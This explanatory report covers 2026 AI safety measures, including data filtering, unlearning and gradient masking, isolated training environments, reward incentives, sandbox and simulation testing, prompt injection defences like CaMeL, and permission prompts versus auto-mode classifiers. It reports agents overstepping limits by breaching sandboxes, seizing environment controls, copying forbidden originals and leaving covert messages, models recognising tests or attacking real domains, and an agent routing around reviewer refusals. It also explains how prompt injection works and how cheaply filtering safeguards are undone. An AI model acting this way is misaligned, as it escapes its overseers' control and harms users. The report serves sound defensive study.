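Several experiments in 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, in a range of sizes, to look for a trend. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested filtering out whole documents and filtering out individual tokens, which lets a useful page lose one medical phrase and keep the rest. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure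 was about one thirtieth. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its knowledge of biology suffered slightly.

In both cases, the effect grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with little loss of performance on the subjects that were kept. This is encouraging because commercial models are usually much larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed.

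Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins and can help predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Performance on viral proteins fell, more so in larger models, and barely changed on other proteins. However, most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. In the largest model, predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. A filter can therefore lower average performance while doing almost nothing about a particular danger. Restoring the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing, given the right sequences.

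It is hard to tell how thoroughly companies filter their training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered an open-weight model's training data for harmful content, in particular hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

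### Why knowledge is hard to remove after training

A developer has to filter the data before training, the most expensive stage. If a danger becomes apparent later, unlearning looks far cheaper than retraining. Unlearning is difficult, though, because learning one fact changes many parameters, and each of them also helps with other subjects.

Unlearning can therefore change what a model says about a subject without erasing what it learned. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject towards random values and is designed to leave its other representations unchanged. The model then does badly on the subject, but a little further training can restore its performance. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. Undoing document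 filtering took only 1.5 times as much, which is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* found over the safeguards it tested.

Harmful and useful knowledge also overlap. For example, Roland and colleagues note that vaccine manufacture draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. An unlearning method that damages this shared knowledge will impair both. Filters likewise catch harmless documents along with hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

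### Keeping a subject in its own part of the network

Developers can prepare for removal by giving a subject its own parameters from the start. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When an example carries that subject's label, training changes only the reserved part.
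3. When an example is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. Uncertain examples can change the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a document about biology, the whole network learns from it. If a reserved part of the network already handles biology, the missed document mostly changes that part, which the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues tested the method by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computation.

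Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A virology laboratory could use the virology module, while the public used the model without it. One training run supplies every combination of modules, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. For five versions, the modular method needed a fifth as much training.

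*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) instead used some of the filtered-out documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. The unwanted subject was medicine, and the largest models had about 1 billion parameters.

The table shows how much text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

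| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, about 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million, on top of document filtering |
| Document filtering | 85 million; 92 million if related sciences go too | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
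| Document filtering with negative examples | Not tested | 2.09 million |

The two columns cannot be compared because the experiments used different texts, subjects and models. In the first column, masking was as durable as the stricter filter and kept more of the neighbouring knowledge. In the second, negative examples made the model 20 times as hard to restore as document filtering alone did. They also caused a somewhat larger loss on biology questions, though a smaller one than RMU caused.

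Although twenty times larger, 2.09 million tokens is still only about one ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training. Anyone with the model's parameters, the right documents and modest computing power could still undo this safeguard.

### Facts and general skills

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, such as the details of a particular virus. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked for biology when other teams had less success with toxic language. A model can produce rude text without any specialised knowledge, and some models trained without toxic text were easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, possibly because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Missing facts seem to interfere less with learning to refuse, since Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered model learned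 to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one.

General skills are much harder to leave out, because a model learns them from so much of its data. A filter selects text by subject, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge is only a stand-in for selecting text that improves a dangerous ability. For example, Roland and colleagues built a cybersecurity module that held what the model had learned from security research papers, while ordinary computer code stayed in the general training data. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting security papers, but it would not necessarily be as bad at finding flaws in a program, since these are often ordinary programming mistakes.

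A developer can thus leave out a rare programming language like Lisp and still have a useful model, but leaving out all programming would mean giving up a coding assistant. Persuasion, which input boxing was supposed to keep a model from learning, is similarly hard to leave out. A model can pick it up from novels, advertisements and letters, and it needs much of the same understanding of people to explain a diagnosis kindly.

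## Why does training need the channels that isolation closes?

An isolated model cannot practise on the outside world, but an agent meant to book train tickets or search medical journals has to learn on something that behaves like the real sites. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave some models restricted access to internet content during training because certain tasks required browsing. It has since moved its most advanced models to what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world".

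Isolation might conflict with machine learning for four separate reasons:

- Models need broad data.
- Agents need feedback from realistic tools.
- No one specifies in advance what a model will learn.
- Tests in a restricted setting may not predict behaviour outside it.

### Broad data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of material. In a summary of training data for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reported using more than a million hours each of audio and video for GPT-5.5. A million hours is about 114 years. Microsoft's own crawler collected about 1.2 trillion web pages for a recent model, according to Arize, an AI software company, and Microsoft then filtered them heavily.

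This need conflicts with strict limits on what a model may learn, but barely with isolation. Developers collect the data before pre-training begins, so the model can train on stored copies with no outside connection. The main drawback is that the model knows nothing about events after the last copy was made. Broad data does affect isolation indirectly, because a model that has read widely about computers also knows a lot about the kind of software that confines it, and data filters have trouble removing such general skills.

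### Realistic tools

An agent also learns from the results of its own actions, and no stored document records what a website would have done if the agent had pressed a different button. OpenAI's training environment therefore gave agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose job the company had confirmed, wrote in September that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere.

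Adler's objection is more about the staff's access than the model's. A company can cut off the model and still let its researchers work remotely, but their connections then become possible ways out for the model. OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, agents that OpenAI used to attack its own defences found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI says it has since patched or restricted them.

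The live web is also a poor place to train agents. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, point out that real sites are unsafe to explore, hard to reset and rarely give feedback that a program can verify. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* adds that the web keeps changing, so a developer cannot repeat a run under the same conditions. Researchers therefore had reasons to build imitation websites even before the July incidents.

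Chae and colleagues used language models to write working copies of real websites, with tasks whose results a program can check. Agents trained on the copies could also use sites they had never seen, and they improved as the number of copies grew.

Search agents can learn in a similar way. In early experiments, *REDSearcher* (2026) replaced live search with tens of millions of stored documents, because outside search services were unreliable and expensive. The collection had to be large and include distracting material, because an agent that practises on a tidy collection does not learn to cope with the live web.

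Some of these agents do better than agents trained with web access. A fairly small model trained in the simulated web of *SearchGym* (2026) beat a web-enhanced model by an average relative margin of 10.6% across nine benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation, because *SearchGym* also ordered its tasks by difficulty and made sure that every one was solvable.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) more directly compared training with a simulated search engine and training with a live one. On a test that requires collecting many items of information, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3%, and the agent trained on live search scored 45.6%. Both learned to search less, going from about five searches per task to about 3.5. But the agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to four, while the other dropped to 1.5. The simulated search engine was designed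 to leave details out of its summaries, so the agent had to open the pages to get them, whereas real summaries often contained enough detail already.

Training in simulation can thus improve performance, but the agent also learns habits that suit the simulation. In this experiment it learned to be thorough, as the designers wanted. In a less careful simulation, an agent could learn to trust every page it reads, or to expect the next reset to undo a mistaken purchase.

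Cached copies of real pages avoid some of this artificiality, though a copy cannot respond as a live site would. Search Engine Roundtable reports that in a cached search service OpenAI offers to workplaces, pages may be missing or out of date and can still contain malicious instructions. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents to predict real events, argues more generally that closed environments limit an agent's exposure to the open-ended behavior of the world. A forecaster needs fresh results to learn from, but a one-way link could supply them, since it doesn't need to act on the world.

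OpenAI's offline world combines an indexed collection of saved pages with applications the agents can operate. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks training and most testing do not need the live internet. OpenAI still considers a connection useful for teaching web skills, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. The published comparisons support offline training for searching and browsing, but they do not measure how much a model as large as OpenAI's would lose by it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements together slow the release of models.

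### How reward strengthens an unplanned route

Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but the model finds its own way to a high score. Reinforcement learning then changes the model by a rule called the policy gradient ("policy" is the technical term for how a model chooses its actions). After each attempt, the rule makes what the model just did more likely if it earned more than the average reward and less likely if it earned less, in proportion to the difference. In symbols:

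Δθ = α (*R* − *b*) ∇θ log πθ(*a*)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Δθ for the change in them. The model took action *a*, which had probability πθ(*a*). *R* is the reward, *b* is the average reward for the task, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(*a*) is the direction that moves the parameters to make *a* more likely. Whether the developers would have approved of *a* affects the update only if it changes *R*.

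Suppose a task depends on a missing file, so the model can never solve it by permitted means. Once in 1,000 attempts, the model tries a route that nobody planned, which succeeds half the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. In 10,000 attempts, the model will use this route about ten times and succeed about five times. The other 9,990 attempts will earn nothing.

The average reward is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Permitted attempts earn 0.0005 less than this, while attempts by the unplanned route earn 0.4995 more on average. Training therefore makes the route more likely, even if the developers don't know it exists.

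If the model has only these two options and chooses the unplanned route with probability *p*, the average push towards that route is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *q*), where *u* is the route's success rate and *q* is that of permitted means. At the start, this is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.0005. Once the model uses the route in one attempt out of 100, the push is about ten times as strong because rewarded examples come up more often. The habit can therefore grow slowly for a long time and then quickly.

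*REDSearcher* and many other projects use a version of the rule that compares a group of attempts at the same task. With 16 attempts in a group, only about one group in 125 would include a success by the unplanned route. Every attempt in the other groups would earn zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. The only thing the model can learn from an impossible task, then, is to use that route.

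If permitted means also succeed half the time, *u* − *q* is zero and the pressure disappears. A model that has already picked up the habit will still tend to keep it, because ordinary reward discourages the route only when permitted means work better.

Developers can also cancel the pressure by penalizing use of the route. The average penalty per use must equal what the model gains by using the route instead of permitted means, which is *u* − *q*. If monitoring detects only some uses, the penalty for each detected use has to be larger.

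| Success rate of permitted means | Average penalty per use that cancels the pressure | Penalty per detected use, if monitoring detects one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

For the impossible task, the penalty for a detected use of the route has to be five times the reward for a solution. False alarms raise the required penalty because they also punish permitted attempts. If one permitted attempt in 100 triggers the alarm, it rises to about 5.6 times the reward. A penalty also doesn't deter versions of the route that the monitoring misses. These still earn 0.5 on average, so training may shift the model from versions that are detected to versions that aren't.

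If a developer cuts off internet access, every task that needs it becomes impossible by permitted means. If those tasks stay in the training set, breaching the isolation may become the only way to earn a reward on them.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes cases like this. The company's researchers reviewed millions of records from training and testing, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

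On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that required files stored online. The agent worked on the task at length and tried, without success, to reach the files by means it was not supposed to use. Four days later, another run included a task that depended on a database file the agent could not reach. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

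Other agents succeeded and earned a reward. One had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site's interface had no way to do this. The agent gained control of parts of its environment that it was not meant to touch and set the time there. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but got hold of the original and copied it.

OpenAI then measured how common such behaviour had been in a training run that contributed to the research model, which was responsible for most of the July activity. Over the part of the run that OpenAI charted, agents probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often. Cheating in general also increased. OpenAI adds that developers often want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

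OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes that the agents generalised from this training and began leaving each other messages in places not meant for messages. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

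The July tests fit the same account, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The research model had also been in training while the improvised message board and the unintended internet access were available.

This is one developer's analysis of its own models, and it does not prove that reward caused the increase. As a model becomes more capable, it may probe more because it has learned what to look for. The 93% figure also has a simpler explanation, since an agent that cannot solve its task keeps working and has more time to come across the message board. Training two copies of a model, one with the impossible tasks and one without, would separate these explanations.

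Even so, the rewarded cases are hard to dismiss, because the policy-gradient rule strengthens whatever earns an above-average reward. They support the claim that no one specifies in advance what a model will learn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* names "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation.

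### Removing impossible tasks and rewarding honest failure

Removing an impossible task should not reduce the model's performance, since the task teaches it nothing useful, but such tasks are hard to identify. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *What Happened*, proposed first giving every training task to an already released model. Developers would then examine and repair any task that model never completes, unless someone designed the task to be too hard for it.

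This would catch many missing files and broken links. But a task the released model fails may just be hard. If the model solves a task once in 100 attempts, the developers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. If they save money by discarding every task the model fails, they lose the tasks a better model would learn most from.

Developers can also reward a model for reporting that it cannot do a task. OpenAI is extending its grading so that agents earn a reward for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the worked example, a correct report would have to earn at least 0.5 to match the unplanned route.

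The grader then has to tell a correct report from a premature one. If it gives a reward of 0.5 for every report of failure, a model earns more by giving up on any task where its chance of success is below 50%. If it gives a reward of 1 but accepts only a fifth of premature reports, the model still earns more by giving up when that chance is below 20%. A stricter grader reduces the incentive to give up, but it may have to work out whether the task is solvable, which the developers did not know when they set it.

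Models would mainly lose persistence, which developers value. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model for long tasks often kept trying. Stopping is safer when the barrier is intentional but less useful when the obstacle is a temporary fault. Neither OpenAI's plan nor thezvi's proposal includes a measurement of how much ability a model would lose.

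### Tests inside and outside the barrier

During research, when developers are least sure of a model's alignment, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. As it gives the model wider access, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Much of the evidence for widening access has to come from inside the sandbox, so it matters whether the model will behave the same way outside.

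Testers have to choose between realism and safety, as AISI did when it gave its agents the internet access a human attacker would have. A simulated network is much safer, but it always leaves something out. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders or real users, AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

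Those omissions make the simulated network easier to attack than some real ones. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or help from a person could improve the results, which it described as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Because a test can overstate a model's chances in one respect and understate its ability in another, there is no simple way to correct the score. Realistic tests are also slow to produce. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

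A partly simulated test can be both unrealistic and unsafe. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that, in the Anthropic exercise whose fictional target shared a real company's name, the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs but targeted the real domain in a handful.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI named this as the main limitation of its September simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs. Google found that an obviously artificial web address was enough to make a model suspicious. Its engineers therefore let the agent enter a site's real address, and the sandbox supplies an imitation from thousands of simulated sites.

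Better imitations make tests more informative, but they may also make the real world harder to recognise. If an agent has met 10,000 convincing imitations of companies in training, it has good statistical reason to assume that the next company is an imitation too. Anthropic's models had treated real systems as parts of an exercise. Developers can make this mistake less dangerous by penalising harm in simulations as if it were real, so that safe behaviour does not depend on the agent correctly guessing whether it is in a simulation.

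## Why do useful AI systems keep getting wider access?

Each new kind of access lets an AI system do more of someone's work, and the benefit is usually obvious immediately. The new ways it could cause harm are harder to see because they often depend on access the system already had.

Suppose a small architecture practice buys its office manager an AI assistant that at first has only a chat window. She pastes in text, and the assistant corrects a letter or explains a contract clause. A wrong answer can mislead her, but the assistant cannot lose a drawing or send what it has read to an outsider.

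### Files, email, a browser and payments

The manager soon tires of pasting and connects the shared folder. The assistant can now find last year's quotation and update a schedule, but it can also overwrite the wrong drawing. She can reduce this risk by limiting what the assistant can do in the folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three types of access for Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work: read-only, full read and write, and write without delete.

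Giving the assistant access to email saves her more time, since most of the practice's work arrives that way. The assistant can answer a builder's question from the files while she is in a meeting. But it might also send a confidential drawing to the wrong builder, and anyone who knows the email address can now send the assistant text to read.

A browser lets the assistant compare prices and fill in planning forms. Any page it opens may contain text that somebody wrote to influence it, and each page request sends some information out.

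With payment rights, the assistant can pay invoices on the day they arrive. A forged invoice, which was only a nuisance before, can now cost the practice money. A spending cap at the bank of £1,000 a month, for example, would limit the loss to that amount each month, whatever the cause.

Anthropic describes the same progression within the company. It says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while wider access has increased the possible damage.

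Wider access can be worthwhile even if these two trends raise the total risk. Suppose serious failures fall from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while the loss from each rises from £1,000 to £100,000. The expected loss per task rises from £1 to £10. If wider access also saves £30 of work per task, the practice gains on average, though a single serious failure might bankrupt it.

### The dispute over tools and agents

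Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that developers could get most of the benefit of advanced AI without letting it act. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both work out which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries the action out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and leaves the driver free to ignore them.

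Karnofsky thought a tool would have no motive to deceive its user, unlike a confined oracle with its own goals. Most software already separated calculating from acting, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. He allowed that developers might grant more autonomy in stages, for example by letting a system skip human review of one step in collecting data after experience had shown that the step worked.

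The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that agents would outcompete tools, for two reasons. One is economic. When a person has to approve each action, the person becomes the slowest part of the process, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits what a faster machine can add:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the machine's part takes, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If the assistant spends five minutes on a letter and the manager spends five minutes checking it, *p* is 0.5. An assistant ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 minutes to 5.5. Even an instant assistant would leave the five minutes of checking, so the practice will be tempted to drop the check.

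Gwern also argues that being an agent can make an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and what experiment to run next, and these choices help it learn. An agent can also behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds a related worry that a tool looking for the best plan may find one that involves using the AI itself as an agent, because the AI is one of its owner's most capable resources.

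In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) criticised the assumption behind much of this debate that advanced AI would be a single mind pursuing a goal. Researchers had usually borrowed this model from idealised human decision-makers. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a bounded task, which can include developing new systems. A service may act, but it has a defined job, limited resources and an end point. He did not claim that this would make agents harmless. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

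Gwern's economic argument best fits the situation in 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that companies build agents because their customers want them. Companies have also been removing approval steps that slow the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Developers train models by letting them act, but a model still acquires most of its knowledge by predicting stored text, which is closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool.

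Karnofsky was wrong that AI systems would be tools by default, but largely right that they would become agents in stages. Developers have let them take one class of actions after another, usually after testing. His safety argument, however, requires a person to consider what the tool proposes, and if the manager approves everything, her assistant is in effect an agent that acts after a delay.

Drexler's picture describes fairly well how many current products are built. A separate model may review an agent's actions, a sub-agent may handle one part of a task, and login credentials may expire with the session. But one general model often does most of these jobs, and a user can connect it to files, email and the web at once, so the whole product can have very broad access even though its parts are bounded.

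### Why a document can redirect the system

The manager asks the assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. Near the end, the email includes an instruction for any AI reading it to forward the practice's bank details. A person would recognise the trick, but a language model may follow the instruction.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model produces its output from the whole sequence. Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat the email only as material to summarise. In 2022, Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

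He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command to the database separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but the markers are also part of the text. This protection is a form of alignment because it relies on the model's learned tendency to respect the markers.

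A filter cannot simply delete every instruction, because ordinary office email contains many of them. If the manager says "do what Dana asks in her message", the system should follow her instructions. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the manager wanted, and neither may be clear from the wording.

Training has made attacks much less successful. Anthropic reports that on an outside benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate rose to 5% or 6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. Even at 0.1%, 10,000 hostile emails would produce about ten successes. Willison argues that blocking 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers look for the ones that work.

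A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs produced better results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models when a second, automatic check reviewed the models' actions. The attempts covered harms such as data theft and financial fraud. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a similar check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

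Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. These attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Without the second check, the average success rate against Anthropic's newer models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves.

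Hostile instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that hid a request to send out login credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Comparing Claude's actions with the user's wishes helps little here, because the user supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's network and file access would have worked.

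### The rule on combined access

Even if nobody can reliably stop a model from following hostile instructions, a developer can still make sure that following them does little harm. Willison advises users never to combine three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker's text can get a system with all three to fetch private data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one is missing.

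Meta published a similar guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties within a session. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. Meta's version is broader because it covers changes as well as leaks, including changes such as a payment to a forger, which need not reveal any secret.

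| Access | Private data | Untrusted content | Communication or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | What the manager pastes | What the manager pastes | None |
| Shared folder | Yes | Any document from outside | Changes to files |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser | On sites where it is logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Payments | Account details | Invoice text | Yes |

Email has all three by itself, so the rule forbids an office assistant from handling it unattended, which is one of the most useful things it could do. The practice could let the assistant read messages and write drafts, and have the manager send them. It could also use one session to browse without access to private files, and another to work with the files. But if the browsing session passes a summary to the other session, the summary may contain a hostile instruction.

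Willison considers outward communication the easiest of the three to remove. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data. Willison approved of it because it uses fixed rules rather than another AI model that an attacker might mislead. Hostile text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security also said the mode was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

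Outgoing connections are also hard to limit with a list of approved sites. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, and an outside researcher showed that files could leave through that connection. The company now accepts only requests tied to the user's own session. It concluded that approving a destination means approving everything the destination can do.

### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

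CaMeL tries to keep all three kinds of access while preventing untrusted text from controlling them. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the manager types "Send Dana the floor plan she asked for in her last email." The system would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request but never reads the email. It writes a short program that finds Dana's last email, extracts the name of the plan, opens that file and sends it to Dana.
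2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. To extract the name, it gives the email to a second model that has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The software labels each value with its origin and with the people who may see it. The name carries the label "from Dana's email", and the file carries the list of people who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a written policy. It might send a file only to someone who may already read it, and otherwise ask the manager.

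A hostile instruction in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. The instruction might still cause the second model to return the name of the payroll file. The software would then check the label, which shows that Dana has no permission to read the payroll, and stop before sending it. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack.

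Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL therefore completed about a twelfth fewer tasks, which seems a modest loss for an office that handles confidential work.

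However, the losses fall on tasks where the plan depends on the data. If the manager asks the assistant to do whatever is on the list in Dana's email, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the list. Someone must also write and maintain the policies. A strict policy will often require the manager's approval, and she may stop reading the requests. CaMeL also does not check whether Dana's email is accurate, so a summary of a misleading email can still mislead.

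*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers what companies would need to use CaMeL. It notes that a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email full of stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from. Its main technical criticism is that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Older research languages such as FlowCaml can enforce rules about information flow before a program runs.

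### What permission requests cost

Many agents use a simpler safeguard and ask the user before acting. Claude Code originally asked before most commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to dozens of small ones.

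Frequent permission requests also lead people to remove the safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to full access or write standing rules broad enough to permit almost anything. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. A strict restriction can therefore protect people less than a milder one they would keep.

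A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests by making most actions safe enough to allow. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported 84% fewer requests in internal use. The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out any file it can read, and one with free file access could change the settings that confine it.

Developers have also begun to replace the human approver with a second model. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier examines the riskier actions before they run. The company compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Its published counts also show what would have happened if both the tester and the classifier had to approve.

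| Who had to approve | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 | 910 |
| Auto mode alone | 937 | 116 |
| Tester and auto mode | 943 | 110 |

Adding the person to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also got worse with practice, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with files they cared about.

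Automatic review has its own trade-off, which Anthropic measured on an earlier version. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then re-examined the actions the first had flagged, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

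Claude Code's auto mode may perform worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 such scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions. This account is secondhand and deserves less weight than a published study, but it agrees with Anthropic's own finding that the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

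### What developers now recommend

OpenAI recommends letting an agent work freely inside a bounded environment and stopping only higher-risk actions for review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own offices, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A model reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues call this a compromise that does not guarantee security and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

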